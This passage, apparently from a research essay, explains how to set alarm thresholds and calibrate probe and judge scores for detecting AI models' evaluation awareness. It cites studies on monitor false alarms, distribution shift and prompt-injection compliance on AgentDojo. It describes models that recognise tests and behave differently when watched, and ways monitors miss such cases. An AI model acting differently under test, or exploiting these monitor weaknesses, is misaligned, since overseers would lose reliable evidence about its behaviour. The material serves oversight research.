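The differences are greatest at the strict thresholds that a low base rate requires. At a base rate of 1%, the probe with the wider positive scores would be of some use after all, while the one with the wider negative scores would be worthless. The best threshold also changes. In the example with a 10% base rate, it is 1.10 standard deviations above the mean of the negative scores if the spreads are equal. With a slope of 0.6, it is 1.49 standard deviations above, where the hit rate is still 56% but the false alarm rate is only 7%. A builder who assumed equal spreads and used 1.10 would raise twice as many false alarms as at the best threshold.

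We don't know which pattern evaluation-awareness scores follow. Cacioli studied a different kind of evidence, which partly reflects how fluent an answer is, and the study's automatic scoring marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong. Positive scores may spread more widely when a builder labels cases by context, because the tests will then include some that the model recognised and some that it didn't. A builder can easily estimate the slope from the labelled scores already needed to set the threshold.

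Cacioli found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed both sensitivity and the criterion, though he had expected only the criterion to shift. The AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures, so a fixed threshold would have had different error rates at different temperatures. Temperature can't affect a probe that reads only the prompt, but anyone whose probe reads the model's own text should check the threshold again after changing the temperature.

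### How many negative cases a threshold needs

When people can't agree on how to weigh misses against false alarms, they often set a limit on the false alarm rate, such as 5%, and choose the threshold with the highest hit rate that stays within that limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines what it takes to support such a limit. The study covers monitors for four properties other than evaluation awareness, including whether a model will refuse a request, but the statistics apply to any probe.

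The strictest threshold that the data can supply is the highest score among m negative cases set aside for calibration. Its true false alarm rate exceeds a budget α only if none of the m cases fell in the top fraction α of all negative scores. For independent cases, the probability of this is (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident of staying within the budget, the builder needs this probability to be at most 0.05, which gives

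m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

A 5% budget requires at least 59 negative cases (2.996/0.0513 = 58.4), a 10% budget requires at least 29 (2.996/0.1054 = 28.4), and a 1% budget requires at least 299. More negative cases allow the builder to set a lower threshold and get more hits. With 100 negative cases, for example, the threshold can be the second-highest score for a 5% budget and the fifth-highest for a 10% budget.

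Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. Two hundred variants of one agent scenario count as a single case if the monitor must work on new scenarios. The design proposed earlier, with several dozen scenarios, might therefore be too small to support a 5% limit. One of Gao's four settings had only 23 independent negative cases, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count the resulting false alarm rate of zero as a success.

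A threshold calibrated on enough cases can still fail if the monitor's later inputs are different. Gao also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. The probe had to predict whether an agent built on Qwen 2.5 7B would carry them out. Calibration on 100 negative cases gave a threshold whose false alarm rate should have been at most 8.92%, with 95% confidence, but the rate on the test cases was 18.67% (14 out of 75). The calibration and test cases almost certainly came from different distributions, because a result this high would have had a probability of only 0.0017 if the distributions were the same.

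A limit on false alarms also does not determine how many true cases a monitor catches. The monitor with the highest AUROC in the study (0.957) used both activations and text features to identify high-stakes requests. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 64% of those requests. Gao did not measure the costs of review or of blocked actions, so it is unclear whether any of these alarms would be worth using.

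To set a threshold for evaluation awareness, the builder first needs negative cases, which should be tests that the model failed to recognise. Nobody can identify those with confidence. Transcripts of ordinary use can stand in for them, since the model is presumably not being tested in most of them, but they differ from tests in layout and subject, and probes respond to both. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary use could easily have a much higher rate on unrecognised tests.

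### One alarm per token, turn or transcript

A probe can score every token, and an auditor may act on a single turn or on a whole transcript. The false alarm rate depends on which of these counts as one case. If each turn has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm, a transcript with n turns has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

provided the errors are independent. That is 40.1% for ten turns and 64.2% for twenty. If the errors always occurred together, it would stay at 5%. As Gao points out, the rate per turn therefore doesn't determine the rate per transcript. To control the latter, the builder has to take the highest score in each negative transcript and set the threshold on those maxima.

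The same problem can make a good AUROC misleading. In the AgentDojo setting, each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the case. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at the threshold that limited false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, treat these units separately. Their probe reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, and scores every token for harmful hacking activity. For training and evaluation, a language model divided each transcript into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless. The researchers then set the threshold so that the probe would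 flag at most 5% of the harmless transcripts in a validation set. On test data, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. The share of harmless material it flagged varied greatly depending on which unit they counted.

| Harmless material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Whole transcripts | 5.44% |
| All chunks | 10.83% |
| Chunks in wholly harmless transcripts | 0.80% |
| Chunks in transcripts that also contain harm | 21.0% |
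| Whole coding sessions from a separate dataset | 0.56% |

The rate per chunk is higher than the rate per transcript because most falsely flagged chunks come from transcripts with real harm elsewhere. When the researchers read some of these chunks, many appeared to contain harm that the labelling model had missed. An auditor of evaluation awareness could have the same problem. If a model recognises a test halfway through, its later steps may score high without mentioning the test, and a labeller who sees only the text could mark them as false alarms.

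The same threshold also produced different false positive rates on different data sources. It flagged 2.48% of harmless transcripts from the researchers' own simulated attacks, 6.93% of those from deployment, and 19.3% of those from one outside supplier, though the last figure has a standard error of 8.6 points. A developer who had calibrated only on the simulated transcripts would have underestimated the false positive rate in deployment by more than half.

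The labels used in training should also match the unit. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes on chunk labels and on whole-transcript labels. The chunk-trained probes were much better at finding harmful chunks, and the transcript-trained probes were slightly better at ranking transcripts. The metric was AUROC over false alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. In one matched pair, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 for harmful requests and the transcript-trained probe scored 0.641, while for whole transcripts they scored 0.947 and 0.958.

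An auditor who only wants to know which transcripts to discard should therefore train on transcript labels and set the threshold on the highest score in each transcript. Finding the cue that revealed a test requires labels for parts of the transcript and an allowance for late alarms. In 2,828 transcripts with harmful content, the cyber probe's first alarm came in the first harmful chunk 1,586 times, before it 279 times and after it 795 times. The probe missed the other 168 transcripts.

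## Turning probe scores into calibrated probabilities

The rule for setting an alarm threshold compares the probability that a case is positive with a ratio of costs. A probe gives only a score, and applying the logistic function to that score doesn't turn it into this probability. Tripling every score would leave the order of the cases and the AUROC unchanged, but it would raise a logistic output of 0.73 to 0.95. The output can be treated as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the cases given 0.7 are positive.

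There is no reason to expect a difference-of-means probe's scores to be calibrated, because building the probe doesn't involve comparing scores with observed frequencies. Fitting a classifier does involve that comparison, but only on the training prompts. With thousands of weights, the classifier can separate those prompts almost perfectly, so it tends to be overconfident on new ones.

### Fitting the conversion

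Recalibration learns a map from scores to probabilities, using labelled cases that played no part in building the probe. The logistic version, often called Platt scaling, has two parameters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(As + B)))

The builder chooses A and B by maximum likelihood. A value of A below 1 moves overconfident outputs towards 0.5, and B shifts all outputs up or down. If A is positive, the order of the cases doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same.

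This formula is exactly right under the equal-spread model of the previous section. There the likelihood ratio at score x was e^(d′x), so if r is the base rate, the log-odds that a case is positive are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = d′x + ln(r / (1 − r))

That is Platt's formula with A = d′ and B = ln(r / (1 − r)). The probe from Nguyen and colleagues has a d′ of 1.27, so a score one unit of spread above the halfway point corresponds to a probability of 0.78 when half the cases are positive. If positive and negative scores differ in spread, the log-odds also contain a term in x², and the logistic map will be somewhat wrong for extreme scores.

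Isotonic recalibration assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbours whenever the share of positives would otherwise fall as the score rises. Suppose eight cases, from lowest score to highest, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so they merge and both get 1/2. The fifth, sixth and seventh merge and each get 2/3. The result is 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1.

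The example also shows that isotonic recalibration can be unreliable on small samples, since a single positive case at the top of the score range was enough to produce a probability of 1. The logistic map is usually safer with a few hundred labelled cases, but with thousands, isotonic recalibration can correct shapes that the logistic map's two parameters can't. Isotonic output is always a step function, even when the scores vary smoothly, so its steps are not evidence of two internal states.

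### Checking the probabilities

One checks calibration by sorting fresh labelled cases into bins by stated probability and counting the positives in each bin. The table below uses 1,000 invented cases, half of them positive. For simplicity, every case in a bin has the same stated probability.

| Stated probability | Cases | Positive | Observed share | After logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
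| 0.05 | 300 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 150 | 51 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 99 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 255 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the stated probability. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points lie above the diagonal at low stated probabilities and below it at high ones, which usually indicates overconfidence. A logistic map with A of about 0.59 and B = 0 removes nearly all of the error.

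Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two columns, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. For the table it is

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.087

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If bin k holds a share w_k of the cases, with stated probability p_k and observed share o_k, it splits into two parts:

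Brier = Σ w_k (p_k − o_k)² + Σ w_k o_k(1 − o_k)

Recalibration can remove the first sum, but the second shrinks only if the probe separates the cases better. In the table the sums are 0.008 and 0.169, so the Brier score is 0.177, and perfect recalibration would lower it only to 0.169. A monitor that output 0.5 for every case would have an ECE of zero here and a Brier score of 0.25, so a low ECE alone is not a good reason to choose a monitor.

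ECE is also unreliable in small samples, because chance produces gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. With 100 cases split evenly between bins at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a perfectly calibrated monitor would have an ECE of about 0.07, close to that of the badly overconfident one in the table. Pooling datasets can also hide miscalibration. If a stated 0.7 corresponds to 90% positive cases in one dataset and 50% in another of the same size, the pooled diagram looks perfect even though the probability is wrong for both. Each source of transcripts should therefore have its own reliability diagram.

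### What the high-stakes probes show

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ran into the calibration problem when they tried to combine a probe with a monitor that takes more compute. Their probe uses activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether a conversation could lead to significant harm, as a request for medical advice might. They trained it on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested it on six other datasets, including medical notes, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

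McKenzie and colleagues had a probe score every input and sent the uncertain cases to a larger language model. If the probe's scores were calibrated, the uncertain cases would be those near 0.5. They instead sent the cases nearest the median score because of what they call "imperfect probe calibration".

Sending the cases nearest the median probe score to a larger model works on the original test sets, where exactly half the cases are positive and the median falls between the two groups. It would fail with a lower base rate. If a probe had an AUROC of 0.95 and equal spreads, and only 10% of cases were positive, the median score would belong to a typical negative case with about a 1% chance of being positive. The larger model would then review conversations that were already clearly negative. Monitoring for rare events therefore requires calibrated probabilities to identify the uncertain cases.

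The probes' performance also varied across datasets. Scoring a conversation by its highest-scoring token nearly matched the best probes on one set of medical dialogues but was less consistent elsewhere, perhaps because a few specific words were enough to classify those dialogues. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting to the training data significantly improved performance. These results measure how well the probes rank conversations, but if ranking depends this much on the source, a single map from score to probability is unlikely to suit every source.

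GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation in the test data from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded conversations rated 4 to 7, along with any that GPT-4o was unsure about. This gives cleaner labels, but it removes the cases for which a middling probability would be appropriate. Similarly, a builder who calibrates an evaluation-awareness probe only on obvious benchmarks and obvious real use won't learn whether a probability of 0.5 is right for an ambiguous agent scenario.

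### Correcting for a different base rate

Builders usually calibrate on balanced data, while the monitor will see some other mix. If r is the base rate in the calibration data and r′ the one in use, the correction multiplies the odds:

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [r′ / (1 − r′)] / [r / (1 − r)]

A score of 0.8 from a probe calibrated on balanced data means the odds are 4 to 1 that a case is positive. If only 10% of cases are positive in use, we multiply those odds by 1/9 and get 0.44. That is a probability of 0.31, so the case is more likely negative.

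| Calibrated on balanced data | 43% positive | 10% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

In Platt's formula, the correction changes only B. For a move from 50% to 10% positive, B falls by 2.2.

The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe from McKenzie and colleagues flags 43% of high-stakes ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a conversation is high-stakes by 43. If half of all conversations are high-stakes, 98% of alarms are correct. That drops to 83% if 10% of conversations are high-stakes, and to 30% if 1% are.

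The base rate of evaluation awareness seems to vary widely by setting. *Claude knows when you're testing it*, a second-hand account of Anthropic's research, reports that a method for translating activations into text detected unspoken awareness in 16% to 26% of safety-test transcripts but in under 1% of real conversations. If a probe is calibrated on data where 20% of cases are positive, a probability of 0.5 would become about 0.04 in a setting where only 1% are positive.

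The formula assumes that only the mix of positive and negative cases has changed, and that each group still produces the same distribution of scores as before. This is reasonable if an auditor runs more or fewer tests of the same kind, but not if someone has rewritten the tests to look more realistic, because recognised tests may then score lower than they used to. In that case, recalibration requires new labelled cases.

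### A probability of what?

No dataset records whether a model believed it was being tested, so the builder of a monitor has to calibrate its scores to some other target. Two well-calibrated monitors can therefore give very different probabilities for the same transcripts if their targets differ. In the sabotage tests described in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first and in 12.7% when it did not. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 36.3% and 26.5%. A monitor calibrated to predict such mentions should average about 0.13 on the Opus transcripts without reasoning. A monitor calibrated to predict whether a transcript comes from a test should give nearly all of those same transcripts a probability close to 1, because they all come from tests.

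The calibrated probability also depends on how a transcript's branches are counted. In these tests, the auditor model could roll a conversation back and try again, and it often did so when the model under test voiced suspicion, so one transcript could have several branches. Suppose the model mentions a test in the first two branches but not in the third. The transcript scores 0 if only the last branch counts, 1 if a mention in any branch is enough, and 2/3 if we average over branches. The *Case-Study* reports all three separately. A probability calibrated to the last branch will be lower than one calibrated to mentions in any branch, partly because the auditor kept trying until the suspicion went away.

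A calibrated 0.3 means that about 30 in 100 transcripts with this score are positive, not that the model is 30% suspicious. Whether the probabilities are graded therefore doesn't show whether the internal state is graded. The invented model A had a state that varied continuously, but its behaviour switched at 0.6. If the target is changed behaviour and the probe measures the state without error, a state of 0.55 gets a probability of 0 and a state of 0.65 gets a probability of 1. Model B had only two states, but a noisy probe would give many of its runs probabilities near 0.5. Reporting how suspicious the model is requires a different scale, such as the cue strength that would produce the same score.

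### Votes that look like probabilities

Some measures of evaluation awareness have a probability's name without its properties. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, show a judge model a transcript and ask up to five differently worded questions about whether it came from an evaluation. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, and the average is called P(eval):

P(eval) = (1/K) Σ v_k

Because P(eval) averages the judge's answers to five questions, it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A histogram of it will therefore have separate peaks whether the judge's internal state is graded or categorical. A middle value also doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was unsure. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but did so over 89% of the time when asked about the interaction's origin. Averaging the answers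 to those two questions gives about 0.5, even though the judge answered each question quite consistently.

The questions don't transfer well between models. For each judge, Li and colleagues tried every set of up to five questions from a pool of 20 (21,699 sets) and kept the one with the highest AUROC on a fifth of the transcripts. Using a fixed set from earlier work instead lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. One question was chosen for five of the six judges they compared but performed at chance for the sixth, GPT-5.4. They call this selection "probe calibration", using "probe" to mean a question put to the judge. The procedure selects for good ranking and doesn't make the votes match frequencies, so a P(eval) of 0.6 from one judge's questions can mean something quite different from 0.6 from another's.

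P(eval) also depends on which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models each judge real-use transcripts from all six, with about 50 transcripts per pairing. Although none came from an evaluation, P(eval) averaged 0.41 for transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5, 0.53 for those from the GPT models and 0.60 for those from the Gemini models. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance, when ideally it would explain none. Replacing up to the last nine messages with ones written by the judge barely helped, and the writer still explained between 8.4% and 11.3%.

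Li and colleagues' correction rescales the scores of real-use transcripts from each model family to match those from the judge's own family, then averages the rescaled and original scores with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose a Gemini transcript scores 0.60, the Gemini average, and the Claude average is 0.41. For a Claude judge, the corrected score is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.58. The correction moved all six judges' AUROCs closer to those from same-family transcripts, so it is useful for comparing judges. A monitor can't use it on a new transcript, because it applies only to transcripts already known to be real use. The simpler remedy, which Li and colleagues also recommend, is to take the real-use transcripts from the judge's own family.

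P(eval) is fairly easy to turn into a probability because it has so few values. For each number of votes, the builder calculates the share of labelled transcripts that were evaluations, then corrects for the base rate, which is 55% in this collection (413 of 746). This also removes a bias that AUROC does not measure. Asking whether a conversation is a test may make "evaluation" answers more common for every transcript, which would make the raw votes too high as probabilities. Li and colleagues report AUROC partly because a uniform increase leaves it unchanged.

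### Estimating the share of aware transcripts

An auditor often wants to know what share of a batch is positive. If the probabilities are calibrated for that batch, their average is that share. But calibrating them for the batch requires knowing its base rate, which is the same share the auditor is trying to find.

Ignoring a change in the base rate can produce a large error. If we calibrate a probe with a d-prime of 1.27 on balanced data, it assigns an average probability of 0.35 to negative cases and 0.65 to positive ones. In a batch where 10% of cases are positive, the overall average is 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.38, nearly four times the true share. The auditor can fix this by using 38% as a first estimate of the base rate, correcting every probability for it, averaging again, and repeating until the estimate settles. If the scores of positive and negative cases haven't changed since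 calibration, the estimate will settle near 10%.

Counting alarms works as well, provided the auditor allows for the monitor's errors. With hit rate H, false alarm rate F and a true share θ, the expected share of flagged transcripts is

q = θH + (1 − θ)F

and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − F) / (H − F)

Suppose the monitor flags 40% of transcripts, with a hit rate of 0.69 and a false alarm rate of 0.14. The estimated share of positive transcripts is (0.40 − 0.14) / (0.69 − 0.14) = 47%. The raw 40% is too low because misses outnumber false alarms. At a low base rate, the flagged share is too high, since the monitor would flag 14% of transcripts even if none were positive.

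Dividing by H − F magnifies any uncertainty in the inputs. With 1,000 transcripts in the batch and error rates measured on 100 positive and 100 negative cases, the 95% interval around 47% is about 36% to 59%. Most of that width comes from the error rates, so labelling more cases would narrow it more than running more tests. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the monitor had flagged 10% of the transcripts, the estimate would be −7%, which would suggest that the share is close to zero or that the false alarm rate was measured on the wrong kind of transcript.

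### Anthropic's 1-to-10 scores

Anthropic's figures for its recent models are a count of this kind. A judge model scores audit transcripts for evaluation awareness, and 6 works as an alarm threshold. According to cheema, the share of transcripts scoring 6 or higher was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Without that procedure's error rates, a reader can't convert these figures into the share of transcripts that truly meet the definition. If the hit rate were 0.69 and the false alarm rate 0.14, as in the example above, the four shares would become 53%, 40%, 38% and 33%, and the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5 would grow from 11 points to 20. The error rates may also differ between models. If the true share were 40% for both Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, a false alarm rate 12 points higher on the Mythos transcripts would account for the whole gap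 between 43% and 36%. The ranking is probably informative, since one procedure produced all four numbers, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

In November 2026 cheema credited Anthropic with a concerted effort to measure the problem but made two criticisms of the system card in which it published the figures. The first is that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave the prevalence of awareness unclear. The 43% counts only awareness that shaped a choice, so recognition alone could be far more common. Publishing the number of transcripts at each of the ten scores would only partly fix this, because scores from 2 to 5 don't separate weak evidence of awareness from awareness that had no effect.

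The other criticism, from cheema, is more serious. It is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An invented example shows why readers need one. Suppose an audit of 100 transcripts finds misbehaviour in two, both among the 57 that scored below 6, and awareness shaped some choice in the other 43. If awareness never prevented misbehaviour, the rate without it would still be 2%. If it prevented misbehaviour in all 43, the rate without it would be 45%. The 43% figure is compatible with both rates and anything in between.

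Recalibration can't narrow that range, because the 1-to-10 score rests on a judge's opinion that awareness affected a choice. Testing that opinion requires changing the awareness and seeing whether the choice changes. peralice did a rough version of this test from outside the model by adding the benchmark label to a honeypot. Anthropic can see its models' internals, so it could rerun a sample of transcripts at each score with the awareness suppressed, using random steering of the same strength as a control. The share of choices that changed at each score would then calibrate the ten-point scale.

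## Choosing an alarm, a graded estimate or both

A monitor should always store the probe score, but the people who act on its output may not need to see it. If they would all flag the same transcripts, a single alarm is usually enough. Otherwise, they need either a graded estimate or separate alarms.

### One alarm for two users

Suppose a monitor gives calibrated probabilities that evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour. Of 100 transcripts, 60 have a probability of 0.03, 30 have 0.2 and 10 have 0.8. A researcher picking out case studies treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so by the earlier rule she flags every transcript above 1/2. An auditor advising on release treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm and flags every transcript above 1/21, or about 0.05.

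| Alarm | Expected false alarms | Expected misses | Cost to the researcher | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's (flags 10) | 2 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 158 |
| Auditor's (flags 40) | 26 | 1.8 | 27.8 | 62 |

Using the other person's alarm would more than double the cost for either of them.

Now suppose that 90 transcripts have a probability of 0.01 and 10 have 0.99. Both users flag the same ten. The expected loss is 1.0 for the researcher and 18.1 for the auditor, and neither could reduce it by seeing the probabilities. The same alarm would suit anyone who counts a miss as equivalent to between 1/99 and 99 false alarms.

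A full scale isn't necessary even for the first set of transcripts. The researcher's alarm is best for anyone who considers a miss 1/4 to 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and the auditor's is best for anyone who considers it 4 to 32 times as bad. A monitor that reported "low", "medium" or "high" would be enough for all of them.

### The four combinations of state and behaviour

How much users disagree about which runs to flag depends partly on whether the internal state is graded and whether behaviour switches. The table gives an invented example of each combination. Each cell shows the best threshold and, in brackets, the share of runs flagged, for users who consider a miss as bad as 1, 5 or 20 false alarms.

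| Internal state | Behaviour against probe score | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | Gradual | 0.50 (50%) | 0.17 (83%) | 0.05 (95%) |
| Graded | Switching | 0.70 (30%) | 0.60 (40%) | 0.53 (47%) |
| Two-state | Gradual | 0.50 (50%) | −0.45 (85%) | −1.28 (97%) |
| Two-state | Switching | 0.50 (50%) | 0.48 (50%) | 0.47 (50%) |

In the graded, gradual example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the chance of changed behaviour equals the score. An alarm discards much of this information. A run at 0.45 is more than twice as likely to show changed behaviour as one at 0.2, yet neither triggers the researcher's alarm. The scale has no natural threshold, so each user has to set one by weighing the harm from missed cases against the harm from false alarms.

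If the state is graded but behaviour switches at a certain level, the alarm threshold should be at that level or slightly below it. Here the switch is at 0.7 and the probe error is 0.1. Users can then learn most of what they need to know about the current run from the alarm. But, as with the invented model A, the alarm doesn't show how close the run was to the switch, so an auditor who expects the next model to be more suspicious should also look at the scores.

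In the two-state examples, half the runs are at 0 and half at 1, and only the high state changes behaviour. With a probe error of 0.77, the two groups' scores overlap, so average behaviour changes gradually with the score, and a middling score leaves it unclear which state the model is in. An alarm alone doesn't show that uncertainty. The best threshold for the alarm is where the likelihood ratio reaches the value set by the base rate and the relative harm of misses and false alarms. It would be higher if the high state changed behaviour only some of the time.

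With a probe error of 0.1, the two groups are far apart, so the threshold belongs in the gap between them and an alarm loses almost no information.

The two gradual examples have nearly the same flagging rates, although the internal state is graded in only one of them. A builder can therefore choose an alarm, a graded estimate or both without knowing which kind of state the model has. This helps because the tests for two states may well be inconclusive. The kind of state does matter when deciding whether to improve the probe. A more accurate probe would separate the overlapping groups in the two-state example, but it wouldn't make the graded example any easier to divide.

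If behaviour does not change with the level of evaluation awareness, no threshold is useful, because flagging recognised tests would only discard valid results. The behaviour of the agents that Hsu and Arnesen studied changed little when they were told only that they were being evaluated. For such agents, the alarm should detect a belief about the test's objective.

### Does a graded score always win?

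A score is at least as useful as an alarm, and sometimes more useful, to a user who knows what each score means and chooses a threshold before seeing the results, because that user can derive the alarm from the score. Real users often don't know what the scores mean and don't choose a threshold in advance.

A number that looks like a probability can mislead. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) studied models that return a score from 0 to 1 for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a message. They set a limit on the share of positive cases, such as harmful messages, among those the system lets through. If the scores were calibrated, letting through everything below 0.15 would keep that share at 15% or less. They tested three ways of choosing the cutoff score, with six limits and 47 combinations of model and dataset.

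| Method for choosing the cut | Settings with a measurable share | Settings over the limit | Average excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the limit itself as the cut | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 |
| Take the best cut that meets the limit on calibration data | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 |
| Require a statistical test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 |

In one of the worst cases, the limit was 15% but 60.9% of the messages that got through were harmful. The statistical test counts the positives, K, among the N calibration cases below a candidate cut. It accepts the cut only if there would be at most a 10% chance of seeing K or fewer positives when their true share is at the limit. Even with no positives, a 5% limit requires at least 45 cases below the cut. The test is so strict that no cut passed in 129 of the 282 settings, where the system would have had to block everything.

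These results count against reading raw scores as probabilities, and an alarm with a carelessly chosen threshold would be just as bad. But the test uses only the order of the scores, so it can support a reliable alarm even when the scores are badly calibrated.

Choosing the cutoff after seeing the results is also risky. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the resulting bias for a medical questionnaire by drawing simulated studies from a large database. When each study picked its own best cutoff, it overstated the hit rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000. These simulations didn't include a preference for a particular result, which a developer judging its own safety test might have. In the first set of 100 transcripts, such a developer could reduce the flagged share from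 40% to 10% by raising the cutoff from 0.15 to 0.25. The remedy is to record the cutoff before running the test, and the scores can still be reported.

Staff who see a score of 0.37 during a live run must still decide whether to stop it. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software system for running probes on live models, has inline probes that can abort a generation and asynchronous probes that only observe. The operator can also specify whether a generation should continue or stop if an inline probe fails. An evaluation team could divide the work in the same way, acting on an alarm and keeping the graded scores for later analysis.

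### Accept, review or set aside

A middle course is to use two cuts. The auditor accepts transcripts below the lower cut, sets aside those above the upper cut, and sends the rest for review. If a review costs R and always gives the right answer, the expected costs for a transcript with probability p are

accept: p × C_M

set aside: (1 − p) × C_F

review: R

where C_M and C_F are again the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Review is therefore cheapest when

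R / C_M < p < 1 − R / C_F

Suppose the loss is 5 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.25 for a review. The auditor should then accept transcripts with estimates below 0.05, set aside those above 0.75 and review the rest. In the first set of 100 transcripts, this means accepting the 60 with an estimate of 0.03, reviewing the 30 at 0.2 and setting aside the 10 at 0.8, for a total expected loss of 9 + 7.5 + 2 = 18.5. The best single alarm, with a threshold of 1/6, would have an expected loss of 35. If the loss from a review were more than 5/6, no transcript would be worth reviewing and the two cuts would merge into one.

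*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) applied this kind of rule to requests for help with hacking. A probe that needs little compute classifies the clear cases, and a language model classifies those whose scores fall between the two cuts. The simplest version put the cuts at equal distances from the alarm threshold, but the researchers found that choosing them separately on validation data worked better. The example above shows why, since its cuts of 0.05 and 0.75 are at very different distances from its alarm threshold of 1/6.

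The Gemini researchers also reported their error weights, which were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Some combinations of probe and language model had a lower weighted error rate than the language model alone, although most of the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Widening the review zone to send the language model more cases increased the error rate beyond a certain point.

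Evaluation awareness is harder to review because the reviewer may have little evidence. AISI describes the typical monitor as an AI agent that reads another agent's actions and reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without leaving a sign in either. If reviewers in the example catch only 80% of positive cases but raise no false alarms, the expected loss from a review is 0.25 + p, and the cuts move to about 0.06 and 0.38. The auditor should then set aside many transcripts that a perfect reviewer could have settled. A rerun with awareness suppressed might be a better second check than another reading of the text. If no second check is available, the auditor has to merge the middle group with one of the others, and Messoudi and Mansar's rule is to treat uncertain cases as positive.

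### Four uses of the monitor

A team triaging transcripts for review needs a ranking. If it has time to read 40 of the first set of 100, reading the 40 with the highest scores should find 14 of the 15.8 expected positives. With only the researcher's alarm, it would read the ten flagged transcripts and 30 others at random, and find about 10.6. Reading a few low-scoring transcripts at random would also help it estimate how many positives it misses.

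AUROC isn't always the best way to choose a probe for this job, because only the top of the ranking matters. In an exploratory analysis of refusal prediction, Gao trained a monitor to do well at false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its hit rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% with false alarms limited to 10%. A version trained for a 5% limit did worse than the original, so the team should check the result at the review rate it plans to use.

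An auditor who discounts a test result needs a graded estimate to decide how much to discount it. Suppose the model misbehaved in 3 of the 100 transcripts. The probabilities imply that awareness changed behaviour in about 16. If it hid misbehaviour in all of those, the true rate is about 19%, and if it caused the three observed cases, the true rate is zero. The second possibility matters because Hsu and Arnesen's agents did worse in evaluations than in production. Counting only the researcher's ten alarms would give an upper figure of 13%, which is too low. The auditor should also decide in advance how to act on the estimate, for example by not counting the test if the upper figure exceeds 10%. If the range is wide, the auditor has reason to rely more on other evidence, such as the monitoring in deployment and adversarial auditing that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists alongside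 fixed tests.

Comparing models with a shared alarm threshold is unreliable because a score of 0.6 can mean different things in two models. Giving both monitors the same false alarm rate doesn't fix this, since their hit rates can still differ. Suppose 40% of runs are positive in both models and both monitors have a false alarm rate of 14%. A monitor with a hit rate of 57% would flag 31% of runs and one with a hit rate of 80% would flag 40%, a gap due entirely to the probes. A comparison should report each model's estimated share of positive runs, corrected for its own monitor's errors, with an interval for the difference. It should also measure behaviour directly where possible, as peralice did for the two versions of Fable.

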